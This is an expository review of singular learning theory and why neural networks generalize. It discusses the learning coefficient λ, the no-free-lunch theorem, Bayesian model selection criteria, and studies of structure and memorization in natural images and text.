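Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought Skalse's criticism was unclear. Skalse had written that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map, but λ is a function of the truth, the prior and that map. Foré considers λ/n a very satisfying answer for Bayesian learning because it gives the average error instead of a worst-case bound. He suggested that deep learning researchers are interested in other things, such as SGD and small samples. Both descriptions of the theory are accurate, because the formula takes the map as an input but does not identify which maps give natural truths a low λ.

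Skalse also argued that good generalization in the limit of infinite data was never mysterious. If a class of functions has a finite VC dimension, a learner that minimizes training error will, with enough data, get arbitrarily close to the best error in the class. When a commenter questioned whether this classical account was adequate, Skalse said he meant only the case where there is enough data to outweigh the learner's initial preferences. For smaller samples, he called the theory's result a "Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good generalization only relative to the learner's prior.

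That description does not fit Watanabe's limit, which holds for each truth separately, not just on average over truths drawn from the prior. It fits finite samples better, because the prior-dependent constant term in the free energy can then outweigh λ log n.

### No learner beats chance on every labeling

The reader asked for a procedure that works without any knowledge of the truth. The no-free-lunch theorem, which has a short proof for classification, shows that no such procedure exists.

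Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and K classes, and a learner has seen labels for all but u of the inputs. There are K^u ways to label the unseen inputs. Whatever class the learner predicts for an unseen input x, exactly K^(u−1) of these labelings agree with it, because the other u − 1 inputs can have any labels. The prediction is therefore right in K^(u−1)/K^u = 1/K of the labelings. The same holds for every unseen input, so every learner's accuracy on the unseen inputs, averaged over all labelings, is 1/K, however it uses the training data.

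With two classes and three unseen inputs, for example, there are eight possible labelings. A learner that predicts class 0 for every input gets three right in one labeling, two right in three labelings, one right in another three, and none right in the last. Across all eight labelings, that is 12 correct predictions out of 24. A learner that predicts class 1 for every input also gets 12.

Log loss gives a similar result. As with fresh random labels, the learner minimizes its average loss at an unseen input by giving each of the K classes probability 1/K, and the minimum is log K.

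Averaging over all labelings is equivalent to giving each image a random label and keeping it fixed. A learner that beats chance on photographs must therefore do worse than chance on some other labelings of the same images, and any explanation of its success must assume something about which labelings occur. The random-label experiments support the same conclusion. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* argues that they rule out complexity measures that depend only on the class of functions and not on the labels. It is therefore not a defect in λ that it depends on the truth.

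The no-free-lunch theorem is compatible with Watanabe's formula, which predicts a falling error for every truth that the model can represent, because the formula applies only when n is large. Take 1,000 inputs with noisy binary labels and a model that has a separate probability for each input. This model is regular, with 1,000 parameters, so λ = 500. The predicted error λ/n falls to 0.05 nats at 10,000 examples, when the learner has seen each input about ten times. By then almost no unseen inputs remain, and the theorem applies only to those. To generalize to unseen inputs, a learner needs a model that favors some labelings over others, and the truth has to be among those it favors.

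The assumption about the data can be quite general. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2024) note that virtually all datasets drawn uniformly at random have high complexity. They argue that real problems disproportionately produce low-complexity data and that neural networks are also biased toward low complexity. If so, averaging over all labelings gives almost all the weight to cases that rarely arise. But the no-free-lunch theorem can't be used to check their argument, because it holds regardless of which data occur in practice.

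### When a low λ explains a low error

For a Bayesian learner that can represent the truth, the expected generalization error times the number of examples n tends to λ, so explaining a low error by a low λ can be circular. Suppose a network has an excess loss of 0.05 nats after 10,000 examples. Multiplying these gives λ = 500. Saying that the error is low because λ is only 500 would then restate the measurement.

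Even a λ calculated this way can be used to make some predictions. Suppose the test loss is 0.350 nats after 10,000 examples and 0.325 after 20,000. If the loss has the form L₀ + λ/n, then λ = 500 and L₀ = 0.300, and the loss after 40,000 examples should be 0.3125. A third measurement could contradict this prediction. If it agrees, it confirms only that the excess loss falls as 1/n, and does not explain why λ is 500 rather than 500,000.

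To explain the size of the error, we need to obtain λ without using test results. This is possible because λ is defined as the rate at which a volume of parameters shrinks. The three main ways are to calculate λ from a known true distribution, estimate it from training data, or use a model selection criterion that accounts for it.

### Calculating λ from a known truth

In reduced-rank regression, the rank of the target determines λ exactly, so λ/n predicts the error before training. This explanation is not circular, because it combines an explicit premise, that the target has low rank, with a proof that low rank makes the target easy for this model to learn.

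A commenter on Skalse's post proposed the same kind of argument for neural networks. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data and the learner has four. The spare unit gives the learner many extra ways to represent the truth, so λ is lower than it would be if the truth required all four units. For tanh networks with one input and one output, a typical four-unit truth gives λ = 4. With a typical three-unit truth, the local coefficient is 3.5 where the spare unit contributes nothing to the output and 3.25 where two units together reproduce one true unit. λ is the smaller of these values, 3.25.

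Skalse asked whether this assumes that a network's preferences match our own expectations about the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that smaller networks better match the process that generates the data. Skalse considered the two assumptions equivalent if networks favor functions that small networks can compute, which he thought was not hard to justify. The disagreement is therefore mostly about wording. Both accounts combine a fact about the model with an assumption about the world, and the theorems establish only the fact about the model.

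The main limitation of this approach is that it needs a mathematical description of the truth. We have one for data we generate ourselves, but not for photographs. Murfet listed only a few results specific to neural networks: learning coefficients for tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks and Aoyagi's work on deep linear networks. He considered them far from an answer to the second problem.

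Even with a description of the data, λ may not give the error at a realistic sample size. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that because networks have so many parameters, the theory's approximation can have very large errors at finite n, perhaps exponential in something like the number of parameters.

### Estimating λ from training data

Using the estimate λ̂ to explain test error is not circular, because computing it requires no description of the truth and no test labels. But predicting an error of λ/n requires the actual value of λ, which is what researchers trust least about the estimate.

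In his AXRP interview, Murfet said he had been extremely pessimistic about estimating λ in large models and was surprised by how accurate the estimates were for deep linear networks. But he said researchers have basically no idea whether the values for language models are right, and that the values are most likely wrong. He has more confidence in changes in λ̂ during training, which seem to reflect real changes inside a model. He could not see how anyone would confirm the values for larger models without fundamental theoretical advances, which he did not expect soon.

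The reader of Hoogland's post was right that a test set is much better if we only want to know how well a network predicts. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is only about 0.36 percentage points. Hoogland agreed that a test set is more or less enough when new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. He hoped to learn how changes in the distribution affect a model's behavior, though he said that existing results did not yet cover this. Bushnaq's later bound, which uses prior volume instead of λ, applies even when the distribution changes.

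An estimate of volume can still contribute to an explanation. If a region of parameter space fits all the training labels almost perfectly and has prior probability v, then the evidence for those labels is at least about v. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, the log evidence almost never exceeds −115,129 by more than a few nats. If we found a region that fitted the CIFAR-10 labels with v = e^(−20,000), we would know from the training data alone that the labels were not random. We would also know that a Bayesian learner, predicting each label from the ones before it, had a total loss of at most about 20,000 nats over the 50,000 examples, or 0.4 nats per example, compared with 2.3 for guessing.

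Such a measurement would show that this network can learn the labels efficiently, but not which feature of photographs gives the region its large volume, or whether we should expect the same for a new kind of data.

### Choosing a model when the truth is unknown

Statisticians choosing between models don't know the true distribution either. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the free energy by adding ½ log n per parameter to the training loss of the best fit. This is correct for regular models, but for singular models the added term should be λ log n, where λ depends on the true distribution.

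Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which Carroll describes as a generalization of the BIC to singular models, estimates the free energy without calculating λ. It relies on the identity Maurer and colleagues used, in which the free energy equals the area under the curve of total training loss nLₙ against inverse temperature β from 0 to 1. Since the interval has length 1, the area equals the height of the curve at some point within it. Watanabe showed that this point is close to β = 1/log n when n is large. WBIC is the average of nLₙ over the posterior at β = 1/log n.

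As in the formula for λ̂, settings sampled at this temperature have a total loss that is on average about λ log n above that of the best setting, which matches the penalty in the free energy. For the regression model with 40 parameters and a true rank of 1, λ = 14. With 1,000 examples, the penalty is about 97 nats, whereas the BIC penalty is 138. Sampling recovers the smaller penalty without using the rank as an input.

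Murfet says that statisticians widely use WBIC. However, it requires accurate sampling, which is difficult for large networks. It also scores one model on one dataset, so we can learn from a good score that the model suits the dataset, but not why.

*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* introduces the singular Bayesian information criterion (sBIC), which uses exact values of λ instead of sampling. In reduced-rank regression, the penalty depends on the rank we are trying to choose. sBIC is designed to resolve this circularity by considering each possible rank in turn and averaging the results, with weights that depend on the scores themselves.

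Suppose we have 1,000 examples with ten inputs and ten outputs, and we must choose between a noise model, which has no hidden units and predicts zero, and a model with one hidden unit. If the outputs are pure noise, the one-unit model has λ = 5 and m = 2, so its penalty is 5 log n − log log n, or 32.6 nats. If the true map has rank 1, the one-unit model has λ = 9.5 and m = 1, and its penalty is 65.6 nats.

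Let g be the improvement in log-likelihood from adding the hidden unit. Relative to the noise model, the evidence for the one-unit model is about A = e^(g−32.6) if the truth is noise and B = e^(g−65.6) if it has rank 1. We want a single score L that does not require knowing which is the case. If the two models are equally probable in advance, sBIC gives A a weight of 1, which is the noise model's own score, and gives B a weight of L:

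L = (A + BL)/(1 + L)

The equation is circular because the unknown L appears on both sides. Rearranging gives L² + (1 − B)L − A = 0, which has exactly one positive solution because A is positive.

| Improvement in fit, g | log A (truth is noise) | log B (truth has rank 1) | log L (sBIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −16.6 | −49.6 | −16.6 |
| 50 | 17.4 | −15.6 | 8.7 |
| 150 | 117.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

A positive value of log L favors the one-unit model. When the truth is noise, chance patterns produce an improvement of about 16 nats. At that level, sBIC uses the smaller penalty and selects the noise model. An improvement of 150 nats is strong evidence for rank 1, so sBIC uses the larger penalty. An improvement of 50 nats is far more than chance would produce, and sBIC correctly selects the one-unit model. If we treated the model as regular, we would always use the larger penalty and would select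 the noise model at 50 nats.

With this method we don't need to know which truth is correct, but we still need a list of possible truths and the value of λ for each model under each of them. That is practical for matrices, where the possible ranks give a short list, but nobody knows what the list should contain for an image classifier.

### The missing assumption about natural data

More recent discussions have not resolved the objection. According to the published summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, the theory explains why neural networks generalize. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, a post from the spring of 2026, a reader asked whether the theory had not already explained this. One commenter replied that it provides a framework in which Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize poorly, but that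 showing generalization is possible does not explain why it happens. The same commenter expected the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD to turn out smaller than it now seems. Another replied that the theory shows that networks strongly favor some solutions, but not that these preferences are good.

A third commenter questioned whether λ is the right quantity. The theory lets n grow while the network stays the same size, whereas the puzzle concerns networks that are large relative to their data. The commenter guessed that networks usually start to generalize correctly before the terms in λ dominate. A defender of the theory answered that scientists often use such approximations successfully at finite n, and that only experiments can show when they are valid. The commenter replied that theorists can also check particular cases.

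The critic suggested one such case, a learner that accepts any weights whose outputs are within a fixed distance of the training labels. If the network can represent the truth, any weights close enough to a good solution are also acceptable. The acceptable weights then fill a region whose positive volume does not shrink as the tolerance for excess loss goes to zero. By the volume definition, λ = 0 for every such truth, so λ cannot distinguish an easy truth from a hard one. The loss is also not analytic, so Watanabe's theorems do not apply.

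We can still bound this learner's error using prior volume. For a classifier with noiseless labels, let v be the prior probability of weights that give the correct label for every possible input. The evidence for any training set is then at least v, so the learner's total log loss is at most log(1/v), however many examples it sees. If v = e^(−2,000), the average over 50,000 examples is at most 0.04 nats. The puzzle then becomes why v is so large for the labels that occur in practice.

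The objection about data also applies to Skalse's preferred explanation. He argues that the parameter-function map of a neural network favors functions of low complexity, and that SGD behaves much like sampling from the resulting prior. To conclude that networks generalize, he must also assume that the functions behind real data have low complexity. He acknowledges in the comments that this assumption is about the world and cannot be proved mathematically.

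The no-free-lunch theorem makes some assumption about data unavoidable, but "natural data are simple" is not specific enough. Polynomials are also simple to describe, yet a polynomial model can rank functions quite differently from a neural network. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* argues that we cannot separate what makes neural networks special from what makes real-world functions special. An arbitrary function of 784 binary pixels, the number in an MNIST image, would take 2^784 bits (about 10^236) to write down, so the functions we care about must have far more structure. The post suggests that they vary smoothly and that they break down into simpler steps, which suits deep networks. But it concedes that applying results about artificial functions to the real world depends on further assumptions.

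The argument would also be circular if we called data natural because networks generalize on them, since the statement that networks generalize on natural data would then be empty. To avoid this, we need a property that we can measure without training the network, and a proof that truths with this property give the network a low λ or a large prior volume. For matrices, rank is such a property, and Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula supplies the proof. For photographs and text, smoothness and step-by-step structure are candidates, but no theorem yet lets us calculate a practical network's λ from measurements of either.

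## What is known about natural images and text

Researchers have measured several regularities in photographs and text. A regularity could supply the missing assumption only if it separated true labels from random ones and implied a low λ for a particular architecture.

### The dimension of images

An ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of such lists. Their intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways a photograph can change slightly and still look like a photograph. It can be estimated from the distances between neighboring images, because in a set with D dimensions, doubling the radius around an image multiplies the number of neighbors by about 2^D. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Phillip Pope and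 colleagues used an estimator of this kind to put ImageNet's dimension between 26 and 43. They also found that networks generalize better on datasets of lower dimension.

Intrinsic dimension is a property of the images alone, so it is the same whether their labels are true or random. Reduced-rank regression shows how low-dimensional inputs can affect λ. For the earlier model with ten inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula applies with M = 5 instead of 10 if the inputs always lie in a five-dimensional subspace.

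| True rank | λ, ten input dimensions | λ, five input dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 14 | 9 |
| 2 | 18 | 13 |

λ falls by about the same amount for every target, including noise. Even this result may not carry over to photographs, which lie near a curved surface that can extend into every pixel direction. Nobody appears to have derived λ for a nonlinear network from the intrinsic dimension of its inputs.

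### Parts made of parts

Hierarchical composition concerns the labels as well as the images. A face contains eyes, and an eye contains edges, but many different edges can form an eye. Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues turned this idea into an artificial task in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2024). Each class expands into a short string of features, picked at random from m interchangeable strings. Each feature expands in the same way, through L levels.

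Deep networks learned the task from about m^L examples per class, while shallow networks needed far more. With eight classes, three levels, two features per string and m = 8, that is 4,096 examples in total, out of about 16.8 million (8⁸) possible inputs. Interchangeable strings have the same statistical relation to the class, which lets a deep network treat each group of them as one feature.

There is some evidence that photographs have this kind of structure. Antonio Sclocchi and colleagues (*A phase transition in diffusion models reveals the hierarchical nature of data*, 2025) added noise to ImageNet images and had a generative model remove it. As they increased the noise, the class of the restored image changed abruptly at a threshold, while its fine details changed gradually, as a hierarchical model predicts. But the experiment does not give values of m and L, so we cannot apply the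 formula to photographs. The formula gives the number of examples that trained networks need, not λ, which nobody appears to have calculated for the hierarchical task.

### The description length of labels

Another way to measure regularity is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the images. For the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a code that makes no predictions takes about 166,000 bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, 2018) describes a shorter code, in which the sender and receiver train identical networks on the labels sent so far and use them to predict the next ones. This code took about 45,000 bits, or 27% of the original length. For MNIST, it took about 2% of the original length.

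This regularity clearly separates true labels from both fresh random labels and a fixed random table. But the code length is computed by training networks and adding up their loss as they learn, so a short code is just another way of saying, in bits, that networks learn these labels efficiently.

We could avoid the circularity by using the shortest program that computes the labels, but no general method can find that program. Even if we had it, a short program would not guarantee a low λ, as we saw with the polynomial models. The theorem of Urdshals and colleagues connects λ to code length, but only within one model at a time. We also cannot recover λ from the CIFAR-10 figure of 45,000 bits. Converting that figure to nats and dividing by log n gives about 2,900, but the figure also includes the constant term in the free energy and any real ambiguity in the labels.

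### Data with low entropy

Suzuki (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, gives a condition on the data that guarantees generalization for every model, however large. The condition uses the Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution Q spreads its probability over the possible examples z:

H_α = log(Σ Q(z)^α) / (1 − α), for α between 0 and 1.

If all the probability is on one example, H_α = 0. If Q is uniform over N examples, H_α = log N, so exp(H_α) acts as an effective number of possible examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap between test and training loss is, with high probability, at most about

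√(3κ log n / 2n), where κ is the smallest value of n^α exp((1 − α)H_α).

The proof assumes a deterministic training algorithm that ignores the order of the examples. The trained model then depends only on how many times each possible example occurs in the training set. If there are few distinct examples, relatively few sets of counts are possible, so training can produce relatively few models. A standard bound then limits how far any of these models can overfit.

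Suzuki applies the theorem to the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Drawing a fresh random label for each example raises the entropy by log K, where K is the number of classes. This loosens the bound by a factor of up to √K, or about 3.2 with ten classes. But if each image has one permanent label, as in the data of Zhang and colleagues, the entropy of the labeled images equals the entropy of the images alone, whatever the labels are. Fixed random labels therefore give the same bound as the true labels.

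The bound is also too weak for photographs. κ is at least the expected number of distinct training examples. With 50,000 examples, the main term is below 1 only if κ is below about 3,100. Each distinct example would then have to appear about 16 times on average, but photographs in a training set hardly ever repeat exactly.

When examples repeat this often, the guarantee is less surprising, because most test examples have already appeared in training. Suzuki also proves that in the worst case a learner needs a number of examples proportional to exp(H_α), so the condition cannot be much weaker without further assumptions. He acknowledges that estimating the entropy of real data would take more examples than learning does, and that the theorem does not explain the success of existing systems. The theorem also does not cover SGD, and it does not involve λ because it does not refer to the model's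 parameters.

### Modes of text

Work within singular learning theory starts from a different description of the data. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet arrange the probabilities of text in a table, with a row for each context x (a sequence of k tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and a column for each continuation y. They then use a singular value decomposition, weighted by how often each context occurs, to split the table into modes:

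q(y|x) = Σ_α s_α v_α(x) u_α(y)

Each mode pairs a group of contexts, described by v_α, with a group of continuations, described by u_α. The singular value s_α measures the mode's strength. In the simplest case, y always follows the context x and never follows anything else. That pair is a mode by itself, with strength √q(x). The strength is 0.01 if x makes up one in 10,000 contexts, and 0.001 if it makes up one in a million.

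Chen and Murfet computed an unweighted version of the decomposition for the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The strongest mode for single tokens pairs "Additionally" and "Similarly" with a comma. For two-token contexts, one strong mode pairs "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" with "to", and another pairs an opening bracket and a numeral with a closing bracket. Other modes involve line breaks.

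Chen and Murfet keep only the strongest modes and take the closest probability distribution that those modes allow, which they call an effective true distribution. They prove that estimates of the LLC can be almost the same for this simplified distribution as for the full one. In the proof, they compare two runs of the sampler with identical random noise, one on each distribution. If the omitted modes hardly change the gradient of the loss, the two runs stay close. If the omitted modes also hardly change the loss itself, the two values of λ̂ are close.

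The theorem gives an explicit limit on the difference. Let A be the largest change that the omitted modes make to the gradient and B the largest change they make to the loss. With the sampler settings used for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and leaving out small error terms, the two estimates differ by at most

10QA/(30 − M) + 20B,

where Q bounds the size of the gradient and M bounds the curvature. With Q = 10, M = 20 and A = B = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.3.

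These settings require M to be below 30, and it is unclear whether real networks satisfy this. Chen and Murfet cite a small ResNet with a maximum curvature of about 150 and found no measurements for large transformers. They suggest that moderate changes to the settings could raise the limit on M to the same order of magnitude. The proof also uses large batches, but in practice the sampler uses small ones. Most importantly, the proof assumes that A and B are small. Chen and Murfet's main argument for this is that a network without the capacity to store rare patterns has no gradient toward learning them.

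If the assumption holds, λ̂ depends on the patterns a network can detect rather than the full distribution of text, just as the tanh network's estimates depended only on its detectable modes. Raising the sampler's inverse temperature β includes weaker modes in the measurement. The assumption might also explain why estimates for language models are stable even though training rarely ends at a minimum of the expected loss. The weights may instead be close to a minimum for the simplified truth, though Chen and Murfet do not claim to have settled this.

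Singular values are a promising candidate for the missing assumption because we can estimate them by counting sequences, without training a network. For a linear network, Aoyagi's formula gives λ from the rank of the target, which is the number of its nonzero singular values. No such formula exists for a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models.

### Measuring one network on different data

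Measuring λ̂ at the same weights but with different data shows more directly how it depends on the data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) did this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, using a small transformer trained on part of the Pile. The network has two layers of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To get a data-refined LLC, they ran the usual sampler but computed the loss on a different dataset. They also calculated a separate value for each head by letting only that head's weights vary.

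Two kinds of head in the second layer responded differently to computer code. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Multigram heads store common sequences, typically of three or four tokens. Because code repeats variable names and syntax, Wang and colleagues expected λ̂ to be higher on code than on the Pile for induction heads, and lower for multigram heads that store phrases from ordinary prose, and their measurements agreed.

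The two induction heads had nearly equal values on the Pile, but one had a clearly higher value on code. To interpret this difference, Wang and colleagues disabled each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these tended to involve punctuation and other structural features of text.

On the original training data, heads that had memorized more sequences tended to have higher values than heads that followed a simple procedure, such as induction or bracket matching. This resembles the contrast between random tables and modular addition, but within a single network trained on natural text. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates but not their size.

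### Changing the data to change what a network learns

If data shape the LLC, we should be able to choose data that steer a network toward a particular solution. *Patterning* (2026), by George Wang and Murfet, tests this using susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how much a quantity such as the LLC would change if one example became slightly more common. It equals the negative of a covariance across the sampled weights, so a single round of sampling gives the susceptibilities for many examples. Inverting the matrix of susceptibilities gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the network.

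Their first experiment used the same kind of two-layer transformer, with three million parameters. The experimenters used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely tied to the induction heads, then multiplied the weight of those tokens in the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models at each setting. When the multiplier was 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When it was 4, they formed earlier and more strongly, and models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two.

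The second experiment is more directly relevant to λ. Transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. A network could therefore fit every training label either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The omitted strings reveal which rule a network has learned, because only a network that checks the nesting classifies them correctly.

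Since both rules fit perfectly, the free energy formula favors the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings whose susceptibilities differed between the two solutions, and found two types. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and counting from left to right, closing brackets outnumber opening ones for most of the string. They added strings of each type to the data, measured λ̂ in 15 existing models, and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

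| Strings added | Intended effect on λ̂ | Measured effect on λ̂ | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 models learned to count when almost-nested strings were added to the data. Adding almost-equal strings led more models to learn to check nesting, as intended, but λ̂ did not change as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added strings changed the data too much for a method based on very small changes. The shift toward nesting still agrees with the free energy argument, because λ̂ for nesting fell relative to λ̂ for counting.

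We may learn little about the theoretical λ from the experiment. If a network can represent the truth exactly, and we change how often each string occurs but not which strings are possible, the excess loss changes by at most a constant factor. The theoretical λ therefore stays the same, as it did when we changed the input distribution in reduced-rank regression. The estimate λ̂ can still change, because the sampler works at a finite tolerance. So the frequencies of natural data may strongly affect what networks learn without changing the theoretical λ.

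### Natural data also contain facts to memorize

Natural data contain irregularities too, although this report has so far treated them as the regular counterpart to random labels. Much of what people want a network to know follows no rule. For example, English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but the past tense of "go" is "went", and no general rule determines what the capital of France is.

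Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that good predictions can require memorizing even single examples. He assumed that natural data contain many rare subgroups, such as unusual breeds or odd camera angles. If a training set contains only one example of a subgroup, a learner cannot tell whether that example's label is typical of the subgroup or a mistake. Memorizing the label may still improve later predictions, because another member of the subgroup may appear.

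For example, suppose that a tenth of all images come from 5,000 rare subgroups, each with a frequency of one in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 37% of these subgroups appear exactly once, and those subgroups account for about 3.7% of new images. A learner that does not fit isolated examples could lose up to 3.7 points of accuracy. Becker and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why discouraging memorization lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.

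*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) works out how well a learner can apply a rule to new inputs while also recalling the random labels of its training inputs. Each input is a list of d Gaussian numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows the rule, which is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. With probability ε, the label is a random +1 or −1, which counts as a fact to memorize. The learner is not told which labels are random.

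A linear classifier has to trade off learning the rule against memorizing the random labels, because the weights that best capture the rule do not reproduce those labels. Kernel methods, which combine many fixed nonlinear features, can do better because their linear part learns the rule while their nonlinear part stores the random labels. For kernel regression with a squared loss, Farné and colleagues find the ratio of linear to nonlinear strength that gives perfect recall and the lowest test error this method can reach. This ratio is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so the nonlinear part should be relatively stronger when more labels are random.

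With 10% random labels and about 2.2 examples per input dimension (n/d ≈ 2.2), the best possible error on the rule is 20.1%. Kernel regression at the ideal ratio reaches 20.8% and recalls every fact. The gap matters more with abundant data, because the kernel method's error falls as 1/√(n/d), while the best possible error falls as 1/(n/d). At 100 examples per dimension, the leading terms give errors of about 3.1% for the kernel method and 0.7% for the best possible. It is an open question whether any neural network can reach the faster rate and still remember the facts.

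Farné and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images. The networks had to tell cats from dogs, but a fifth of the 6,144 training images were cars with random labels. After training, they froze all but the output layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularization. With untrained features, the amount that gave the best accuracy on cats and dogs left the network unable to reproduce many of the cars' labels. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the network reproduced all 1,228 of them at the best amount. Memorizing the cars' labels is easier than memorizing real exceptions, because cars look different from cats and dogs, whereas an irregular verb looks like any other verb.

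These mixtures make it harder to say what λ should be for natural data. Permanent facts, such as the capital of France, are part of the truth, like the entries of a fixed random table, and a learner with unlimited data must represent all of them. If the random labels were instead drawn afresh for each example, the truth would be the rule plus noise, and the labels would add nothing to its complexity. With limited data, the rarest facts have too little effect to detect, so the complexity of natural text probably keeps growing with the size of the dataset as rarer facts become detectable.

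John Morris and colleagues measured how much of such material language models can store in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained transformers on strings of uniformly random tokens. One random string gives no help in predicting another, so a model can do better than guessing only by storing the strings. As they added more strings, the stored information leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. By this estimate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 450 kilobytes.

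Models trained on real text also memorized more about individual passages as the dataset grew, until they reached their capacity for memorization. With still larger datasets, they memorized less about each passage and generalized better. As with random image labels, the amount memorized is a different quantity from λ.

### What would be enough

An assumption is sufficient only if we can check it without training the network. Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound for truths generated by small ReLU networks has the right form, but the obvious way to check whether photographs meet its condition is to train a small network on them.

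The condition must also suit the architecture. The number of modes is the right measure of complexity for a linear network, but it can overstate how complex text is for a transformer. If the next token in a text is always the one that followed the current token's previous occurrence, every possible next token has its own group of contexts, and so its own mode. A vocabulary of 5,000 tokens then gives 5,000 modes, yet a transformer can predict the text with a couple of attention heads. A useful condition for transformers would have to treat copying as one simple pattern.

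It would be even better to prove that weights that predict the labels well have a large prior probability, because a low λ alone does not guarantee good predictions from a realistic amount of data. Random labels do not need a matching theorem because the evidence bound already covers them.
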